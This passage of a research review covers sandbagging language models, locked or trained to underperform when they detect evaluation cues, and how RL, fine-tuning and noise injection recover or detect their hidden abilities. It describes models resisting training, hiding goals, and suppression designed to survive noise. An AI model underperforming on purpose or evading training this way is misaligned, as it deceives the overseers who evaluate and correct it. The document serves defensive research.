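The team also trained Qwen3-14B to fail at KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors. During locking, a correct program received a reward of −1, and an incorrect one that compiled received +0.5. For comparison, they used a system prompt to instruct an unmodified copy of the model to fail. Reinforcement learning restored the instructed model's full performance within 100 steps, but the trained model stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps.

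Examples of failure made the instructions more effective. With no examples in the prompt, the correctness reward reached 0.374 by the end of training, compared with 0.135 with one example and 0.094 with three.

Jang and colleagues then built models that underperform only when a cue is present. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the cue was a line that imports inspect_ai, a software package for safety evaluations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 50,000 example solutions written by a much larger model, half of them good and half containing deliberate bugs. The fine-tuned model passed about 65% of test cases without the cue, as the original did, and about 20% with it.

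The effect of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. A weakly locked version, fine-tuned for 40 steps on about 10,000 examples, reached two to three times its initial score. A strongly locked version, fine-tuned for 180 steps on about 46,000 examples, hardly improved. Both kept their full performance on problems without the cue, so the fine-tuning had not simply damaged them.

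On BigCodeBench too, reinforcement learning improved models that had only been told to fail. They solved 5% to 11% of the problems at first and 17% to 21% within 150 steps, and their scores were still rising towards the original model's 50%. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help this time.

One model answered biology questions with a search tool. When a question began with an evaluation tag, the model searched for vague phrases such as "biology studies" instead of the virus in the question. Reinforcement learning made it more accurate on untagged questions but less accurate on tagged ones, even though correct answers earned a reward in both cases. The training also rewarded using the tool, which may have strengthened the model's strategy of underperforming by making pointless searches.

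### When rewards have more than two values

A program can earn partial reward by passing some of its tests, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. BigCodeBench has an average of 5.6 tests per problem. Jang and colleagues conclude that these graded rewards make it harder for a model to resist training, because failed programs earn different rewards depending on which tests they pass.

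GRPO amplifies these small differences. Suppose seven of eight programs pass one of five tests and the eighth passes two. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the eighth program gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had passed every test and the other seven had passed none. To avoid this, a model has to make all its programs fail to the same degree, which is harder than making them all wrong.

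This conclusion rests mainly on comparisons between benchmarks that also differ in other ways. In their earlier paper, Braun and colleagues found that resisting training was even easier on KernelBench than on multiple-choice questions, because a program is unlikely to be correct by accident. KernelBench's partial rewards, 0.01 for a program that compiled and 0.05 for one that ran, also helped little because the locked model's programs often did this already.

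Greenblatt and colleagues made a more direct comparison by changing the reward while keeping the task the same. Graded rewards sped up learning slightly but did not change the overall results. In programming, where another language model graded the programs, performance eventually fell because the programs the grader rated highest were not always correct.

### How often the locked models still succeeded

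A reinforcement learning run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would reliably fail to sample a behaviour only if its probability were about 10⁻⁸ or less. Most of the locked models give the suppressed behaviour a much higher probability than this.

| Locked model | Success rate while locked | Did reinforcement learning recover the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Always-wrong | About 5% of questions, if it follows its rule 95% of the time | Yes, to over 50% |
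| Shortest-answer | About 25% of questions | Usually not |
| BigCodeBench, with the cue | About 20% of test cases | Yes if weakly locked, no if strongly locked |
| Biology with a search tool, with the tag | 80% of questions | No |
| Fixed random tokens | Practically zero | No, apart from one odd result |

Among the Qwen models in the table, those with lower success rates did not resist training more strongly. The always-wrong model was right least often but recovered, and the search model became worse even though it was right 80% of the time. Complete solutions probably made up less than 20% of attempts on BigCodeBench, since a program can pass some tests and still be wrong, but their rate would have to be millions of times lower to reach 10⁻⁸.

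The KernelBench model may have come closer to giving correct programs almost no probability, because a model can easily avoid writing one by accident. But a flat reward curve can't show that the probability was very small. If each of the 500 steps used one new group of eight rollouts, the run would contain 4,000 rollouts. Even if none were correct, that would only rule out success rates above about 0.08%.

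These experiments therefore provide little evidence for premise 3, that a policy can keep a behaviour's probability low enough at every usable setting. They show that a model can resist GRPO for hundreds of steps while often earning a reward. The fixed random lock reaches probabilities that low, but only by producing gibberish, which any developer would notice.

### The temperatures the experiments used

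On KernelBench, all training runs used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose a single token decides whether a locked model starts on a faulty approach or a correct one, and the faulty token has a 96% probability and the correct one 4%. Top-p would remove the correct token, so every rollout would start on the faulty approach. These settings don't prevent recovery in general, since the model that had only been told to fail recovered under them, but they may have helped the trained model keep underperforming for longer.

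The BigCodeBench runs used a temperature of 0.7. The team reports only one temperature change, a variant at 0.9, and the strongly locked model still resisted. Both temperatures are below 1, so they make rare tokens even rarer.

More varied text would not necessarily have helped. The locked BigCodeBench model's solutions to the same problem were already more varied than the original model's, with fewer word pairs in common, but they failed in ways that gave GRPO little to reinforce.

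Higher temperatures could have a larger effect on the shortest-answer model. Suppose it picks the shortest option with 95% probability at T = 1 and splits the rest evenly among the other three. If only the choice of letter is sampled at T = 2, the shortest option's probability falls to 72%, and the share of groups of eight in which every sample picks it falls from 66% to 7%. GRPO would then have many more mixed groups to learn from. But if the model still chose by length instead of using its knowledge of biology, the extra correct answers would be due to chance.

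### Training locked models at higher temperatures

None of these papers reports training a locked model at a temperature above 1, which would be the most direct test of whether more random sampling helps. The BigCodeBench model would suit this test well because its reasoning contains an explicit choice between underperforming and performing well. The larger model that wrote its training examples had instructions to include "Because inspect_ai is imported, I will underperform" early in its reasoning when the cue was present, and "Because inspect_ai is not imported, I will perform well" when it was absent.

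After the words "inspect_ai is", the choice between "not" and "imported" therefore indicates which kind of solution will follow. Researchers could read the probability of "not" directly from the model's logits. If its odds against "imported" were 1 in 10,000 at T = 1, they would change with temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Odds of "not" against "imported" | Expected number in 10,000 rollouts |
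|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 520,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 28,000 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 460 | 22 |

These odds are only an illustration. Writing "not" might not be enough, because the import is still in the prompt and the model could return to its usual plan. Researchers could test this with little compute by inserting "not" and letting the model finish its answer.

The full experiment would train copies of the same strongly locked model at different temperatures, for example 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6. Each copy would have top-p switched off and generate the same number of rollouts, and every run would be repeated with several random seeds. The updates would also have to use the sampling temperature, because using a different one and correcting for the difference would cancel most of the benefit. Training an unlocked model at each temperature would show how much high temperature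 itself harms learning.

Before training, it would also help to count the coherent answers, the correct answers and the groups with mixed rewards at each temperature. If the locked model then recovered at 1.3 but not at 0.7, these counts would help show whether rare correct solutions or more varied failures caused the recovery.

Testing premise 3 would also require a stronger lock. Researchers would need a model that writes plausible answers but succeeds less than once in a million attempts, and a way to estimate that rate without waiting for a success. Raising the temperature might well restore the performance of a model that already passes 20% of its tests, but that would be little evidence about its effect on a policy that succeeds once in 100 million attempts.

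### Supervised fine-tuning on good examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model directly on example answers, so it doesn't depend on what the model chooses to try. It was much more effective on the same locked models:

| Locked model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Biology with a search tool | Accuracy on tagged questions fell | 80% to 98% in 10 steps |
| BigCodeBench, weakly locked | Partial recovery | Full recovery in about 80 steps |
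| BigCodeBench, strongly locked | Almost no change | Full recovery in about 100 steps |

The biology examples were good answers that used the search tool properly, and half of them carried the evaluation tag. For BigCodeBench, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the examples, and the team kept the better half, about 5,000 solutions. The import line didn't affect how Qwen3-4B solved the problems, so the team didn't need to know what the cue was. The locked model returned to its own full performance, which suggests that the examples removed its tendency to underperform without having to teach it each solution.

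Password-locked models were even easier to recover. For tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training repeatedly on one good example was often enough to restore most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples as those locked by later fine-tuning.

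Developers may lack good examples when they need them most. In a summary of their paper, Jang, Falck and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks to discover solutions they don't already have. In the paper, they add that a teacher that succeeds only about 5% of the time would supply far fewer good examples, which could change the result.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning on the task itself is the most effective way to recover hidden performance. But it warns that training on examples from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's own style of thinking. It suggests reinforcement learning as an alternative when developers can judge the answers reliably, but leaves testing this to future work.

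Greenblatt and colleagues trained a locked model on examples from a model of middling ability. The locked model usually outperformed that model but stayed below its own hidden ability. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards often led to high accuracy, in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tests this combination on mathematics, science and programming problems. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the locked model was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that gave wrong answers up to 90% of the time. Supervision came from two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, and ten verified answers. Fine-tuning on weak examples stopped the model from deliberately underperforming, and reinforcement learning then restored its full performance.

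Neither method worked reliably alone. Without the examples, reinforcement learning almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. The weak supervisors couldn't fully check the answers, so the model could improve its score without using the ability it was hiding. Raising the temperature wouldn't fix this, because the supervisors would still reward some of the wrong answers.

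## Adding noise to the network instead of its output

Temperature, top-k and top-p act on logits that the network has already computed. Developers with access to the weights can also disturb the network itself by adding random numbers to its weights or activations, which researchers often call fuzzing. Redwood Research's post on countermeasures suggests using fuzzing against exploration hacking because it could force more varied behaviour and make it harder for the model to control precisely what it withholds.

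Weight noise means adding random numbers to the model's weights and generating whole rollouts with the noisy copy. The copy computes different logits, so tokens can change places in the ranking. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) presents this as the main difference from temperature. A token ranked r in the copy still can't have a probability above 1/r, but it may rank much higher there than in the original model.

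### When suppression depends on one feature

In the hardest version of the earlier example, the top token has a logit of 0, 100,000 junk tokens have logits of −20 and the withheld token has a logit of −22. The withheld token comes up about once in 3.6 billion draws at T = 1, and at most once in 100,002 under any combination of temperature and truncation.

Suppose a single feature in the network causes this low logit. The feature is an internal quantity that is 1 when the model detects a situation in which it withholds the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The withheld token's logit is −2 minus 20 times this feature. Each junk token's logit is the sum of 100 contributions of −0.2, each from a different feature.

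Noise then changes every contribution by a random amount with a standard deviation of half its usual size. Independent changes partly cancel when many are added together, so a junk token's logit typically moves by only 0.5 × 0.2 × √100, or 1. But the single contribution of −20 typically moves by 10. If the feature can't fall below zero, it is completely off in 2.3% of noisy copies. In those copies, the withheld token has a logit of about −2 and ranks second, with a probability of 12%. Averaged over all copies, it comes up about once in 280 draws.

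The rest of the output hardly suffers. The junk tokens' total probability rises from 0.02% to 0.03% per position, so 84% of 500-token outputs contain no junk, compared with 90% without noise. The amount of noise matters a great deal, though:

| Noise, relative to each contribution | Copies with the feature off | 500-token outputs without junk | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.003% | 89% | 0.003% |
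| 50% | 2.3% | 84% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 16% | 47% | 7.4% |
| 150% | 25% | 0.01% | 0.003% |

A little noise leaves the feature on, and a lot of noise ruins the text.

Weight noise also helps with behaviours that need several improbable tokens, because the same noise applies throughout the rollout. Suppose one feature suppresses five tokens in a row to a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, and the model would choose each of them 90% of the time if the feature were off. Ordinary sampling produces all five with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. With 50% noise, the feature is off in 2.3% of copies, and 59% of the rollouts from those copies contain all five tokens, so the behaviour appears in about 1.3% of all rollouts.

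These results follow from the assumption that suppression has one fragile cause while ordinary ability has many. If the withheld token's −20 also came from 100 separate features, the same noise would typically move it by 1, and removing it completely would take a shift of 20 standard deviations.

### Noise in models told or trained to underperform

The first large test gave encouraging results. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used models with instructions to answer badly, two password-locked models and one model with an incentive to fail. They ran five trials per test, each of which raised the standard deviation of the weight noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They then divided the best score by the score without noise:

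| Model | Test | Ratio in normal use | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, told to fail | School science | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, told to fail | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, password-locked | Word problems | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Large, with an incentive to fail | Word problems | 1.08 | 1.5 |

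For the password-locked models, normal use means that the prompt contained the password.

Random guessing could explain some of the large ratios. If a model deliberately avoids the right option and scores 5% on four-option questions, noise that made it guess at random would raise its score to 25%, a fivefold improvement without using its knowledge. Guessing can't explain the gains on word problems, which have no options to choose from.

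The Mistral Large test came closest to the situation that exploration hacking would create. The system prompt asked the model to do its best, but a developers' note said that a score above 5% in arithmetic would lead to training that removed its arithmetic knowledge. Without noise, the model solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two of 500 noisy versions solved all 30. This is unlikely to be luck. A model with an average success rate of two thirds would solve all 30 at most about once in 190,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one perfect score in 500 attempts is at most about 0.3%.

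The model's reasoning suggests how the noise worked. In one wrong answer, given without an effective dose of noise, the model wrote that it would answer incorrectly to protect its deployment. The two perfect versions never mentioned the incentive. But the underperformance was easy to undo, since Tice and colleagues could also restore full performance by deleting a phrase about monitoring from the system prompt. The model also already solved two thirds of the problems, a far higher success rate than once in 100 million attempts.

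Jang and colleagues tested noise on their locked BigCodeBench model, which underperforms when a prompt contains a certain import line. They added Gaussian noise to its adapter, a small set of extra weights used in fine-tuning, and raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.03 in steps of 0.001, using three sets of random numbers. Without the import line, accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. With the line, accuracy rose at intermediate noise levels, up to a standard deviation of roughly 0.02. Accuracy then fell towards zero in both cases. Noise also revealed the lock in their biology model with a search tool.

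This rise and fall resembles the pattern in the worked example, but the test conditions favoured the method. The team had created the lock by narrow fine-tuning, and the model reasoned explicitly about underperforming. They also added noise only to the adapter, which may have concentrated the noise on the part of the network that contained the lock. If a model had learned during its main training to withhold something, developers might have to add noise to the whole network. Jang and colleagues used the noise to detect locked models and did not test it as a source of rollouts for reinforcement learning.

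### Weaker results with other locks

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports less encouraging results from experiments led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained models to underperform secretly, and another tried to identify them. Researchers tested noise only after this contest, on the two underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, when they already knew which tasks to examine. Both were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and Cedar had been trained to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model.

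The best score with noise was on average 9.4% higher than the original score on tasks where the models underperformed, and 3.8% higher on tasks where they performed well. The same method had roughly doubled the scores of models that had only been instructed to underperform. A 9.4% gain would raise Cedar's score on a set of hacking challenges from 31% to 34%. Fine-tuning on a single successful example raised it to 59%.

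Some gains were larger. Noise improved Cedar's score by up to 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. That would raise its usual 37% to about 46%, close to the 45% it scored with the password. But the 25% comes from the best of many noisy versions, and the highest of many uncertain measurements tends to be too high. Noise also improved the models when the password was present.

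The researchers then compared each model's gain from noise with how far it had fallen below the original Llama model on the same task. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar with and without the password. They concluded that noise detects underperformance in general, including accidental underperformance from fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness for catching deceptive models, but it matters less for exploration, because a rollout that contains the missing ability is useful whatever caused the underperformance.

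Adding noise to activations has also had mixed results. On the password-locked mathematics model from Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, adding random noise to one layer did not improve performance at temperature 0, and the best of 100 random changes improved it only slightly at temperature 1. Searching for influential changes worked better than random noise on a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, where one such change raised accuracy from 3% to 23%.

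In another test, activation noise raised the rate at which a model revealed a goal its developers had trained it to conceal, from between 0.1% and 0.2% to about 0.7%. For a single token, a fivefold increase in the odds is equivalent to narrowing the logit gap by 1.6. The same increase would raise the probability of a 10⁻⁸ behaviour to only 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is still too rare to expect in 5.3 million rollouts.

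### Noise as exploration during training

Reinforcement learning researchers used parameter noise for exploration before anyone applied it to language models. Plappert et al. and Fortunato et al. developed versions for neural-network policies in 2017 and 2018. Ordinary action noise disrupts individual actions at random, whereas a policy with noisy weights behaves like a slightly different agent that follows one strategy for a whole episode. Plappert et al. adjusted the noise to keep the noisy policy at a chosen distance from the original, while Fortunato et al. learned the amount of noise during training.

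Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, applied the idea to GRPO. At the start of each iteration, their program adds independent Gaussian noise to the weights θ:

θ′ = θ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noisy copy θ′ generates the rollouts, and the update changes the original weights θ. Adding noise to the multilayer perceptrons, one of the two main layer types in these networks, worked better than adding it to the whole network or only to the layer that computes the logits.

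They trained a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters and compared σ = 0.004 with the best training temperature:

| Test | Pass@256 with weight noise | Pass@256 with the best training temperature |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The gap on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three problems out of 30, so it is smaller than it looks. The team attributes the gap to the longer solutions, which give random token choices more chances to disrupt the reasoning. Training temperatures above 1.5 lowered overall performance.

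Noise often reduced accuracy on the first attempt. It lowered the average pass@1 of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 33.8% to 31.9%, and raised its average pass@256 only from 72.0% to 72.5%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, increasing σ to 0.006 improved pass@256 further but lowered pass@1. Another method gave better results at both small and large numbers of attempts. It adjusts the noise according to how confident and repetitive the model's answers are.

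Bai and colleagues also found AIME problems that the starting model failed in all 300 attempts but the model trained with noise sometimes solved. They report that these solutions usually took approaches missing from the starting model's attempts. But a model with a 1% success rate could also fail 300 times in a row, so this is no evidence that noise can produce behaviours with a probability near 10⁻⁸.

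### Several noisy copies in one group

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it matters whether all the rollouts in a group come from the same noisy copy. In the worked example with 50% noise, a group of 16 rollouts would include the withheld token at least once about 3% of the time if they all came from one copy, and about 5.5% of the time if each came from a different copy. The first figure is lower because a single copy tends to produce the token many times or never.

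Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested this by training two models with 7 billion parameters, always with 16 rollouts per prompt. One method used a single noisy copy for each training step. Another took four rollouts from each of four copies and compared all 16. The results are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
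| GRPO, with the temperature raised when entropy falls | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| One noisy copy | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| Four noisy copies in each group | 44.0% | 46.9% |

Four copies scored only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher than GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.5 for each score. The gain was similar for programming, where the score rose from 13.8% to 15.2%.

Their other measurement is more relevant to withheld behaviour. During training, they counted the prompts for which a method produced at least one correct rollout and GRPO produced none, then subtracted the prompts where the reverse was true. This net count stayed positive throughout training with four copies. It was negative when they raised the temperature instead, and many of the extra failures contained no readable answer. Adding noise to the weights can therefore produce some correct answers that raising the temperature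 does not, at least on problems within the models' ordinary abilities.

Their optimiser, IVON, learns a separate noise level for each weight. When the team replaced these learned levels with equal noise of the same overall size, the four-copy method did worse than GRPO. Making the noise about three times larger reduced its accuracy to zero. Generating rollouts from several copies made training take about 1.5 times as long.

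Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation, and the rounding errors add noise to the network as a side effect. *QeRL* (2025) finds that these errors make sampling more random and can aid exploration. But rounding gives the same errors every time, so a quantized model amounts to a single noisy copy. In the worked example, a single copy with 50% noise would have only a 2.3% chance of switching the feature off. If that copy left the feature on, generating more rollouts from it would barely help.

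### What the update does with a noisy success

A rollout from a noisy copy creates the same difficulty for the update as one from a hotter sampler. Bai and colleagues correct for this with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

w = min(π(token) / π′(token), C)

where π is the original policy, π′ is the noisy one and C is a cap. The correction improved their results, raising average pass@256 from 74.3% to 76.9%.

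However, for a token that the original policy gives almost no probability, the correction would remove nearly all the benefit. In the worked example, the token has a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the original policy and 12% in a copy with the feature off. Its weight is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so even a successful rollout would barely affect the token's logit. The cap doesn't help, because it only limits weights that are too large. Venkatkrishna and colleagues' four-copy method also needed this kind of correction, applied to whole rollouts, to keep training stable.

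Another option is to calculate the update inside the noisy copy and apply it to the original weights. The token then gets a full-strength update, but it may remain improbable in the original model. Suppose the update raises the token's logit in the copy from −2 to 1, which makes it the most probable token there. The feature is off in that copy, so the update isn't calculated to weaken the feature's effect. In the original model, where the feature is on, the logit rises only from −22 to −19. The token would still be drawn only about once in 180 million samples, but it now ranks above the junk, so a high temperature with a small top-k could reach it.

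Developers could avoid both problems by fine-tuning the original model on successful rollouts, using them as demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning restored the locked models' abilities from relatively few examples, so noise would need to produce only a few successes that a scoring rule could recognise. This method would suit tasks such as finding a secret password, where a correct answer is easy to check but almost impossible to guess.

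One experiment repeated Greenblatt and colleagues' expert iteration on the password-locked mathematics model, but added random noise to the activations during the attempts. The noise never clearly improved the result. The same kind of noise had already been found to barely increase the number of correct answers, so fine-tuning had few additional successes to learn from. Noise in the weights might do better. It has given encouraging results in evaluations of locked models, but the training results come from models that weren't withholding anything.

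### Suppression that survives noise

A policy could also withhold behaviour in a way that noise doesn't easily disturb. In its post, Redwood Research leaves open whether fuzzing could work against a model trained to withhold robustly. In the worked example, with 50% noise, a contribution of −20 from one feature disappears in 2.3% of copies. If the same contribution were spread over 100 independent features, it would disappear in fewer than one in 10⁸⁸ copies.

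How a model withholds behaviour may matter as much as how many features are involved. Noise seems to have interrupted Mistral Large's written reasoning about the incentive, but a trained reflex doesn't need such reasoning. The model that concealed its goal had been trained specifically not to reveal it, which may be why noise helped so little. Cedar's imitation of a weaker model may have been a similar reflex.

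Noise can also damage the ability that developers are trying to find. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if noise disrupts the underperformance more than the task. Their tests used multiple-choice questions and grade-school word problems, and they expect weaker results on harder tasks that depend on more fragile abilities. An attack on a computer system, for example, might need hundreds of correct steps, and the noise that switched off the suppression would have to leave nearly all of them intact.

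### Rollouts from several models

Training several models together, as discussed earlier, also makes rollouts more varied, without adding noise. Noisy copies share the original's weights, so any suppression that the noise doesn't remove remains in every copy. Separately trained models are more likely to differ in which behaviours they suppress.

Models from the same developer may still withhold the same behaviours, because they may share training data or descend from a common version. The other models must also be capable of the behaviour, and a new ability may exist only in the strongest model. Noisy copies start with almost all of the original's abilities, so they don't require a second model of similar strength. The original policy may give a successful rollout almost no probability, whether it comes from another model or a noisy copy. Training would then have to imitate the rollout directly,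 or leave out the correction and accept the resulting instability.
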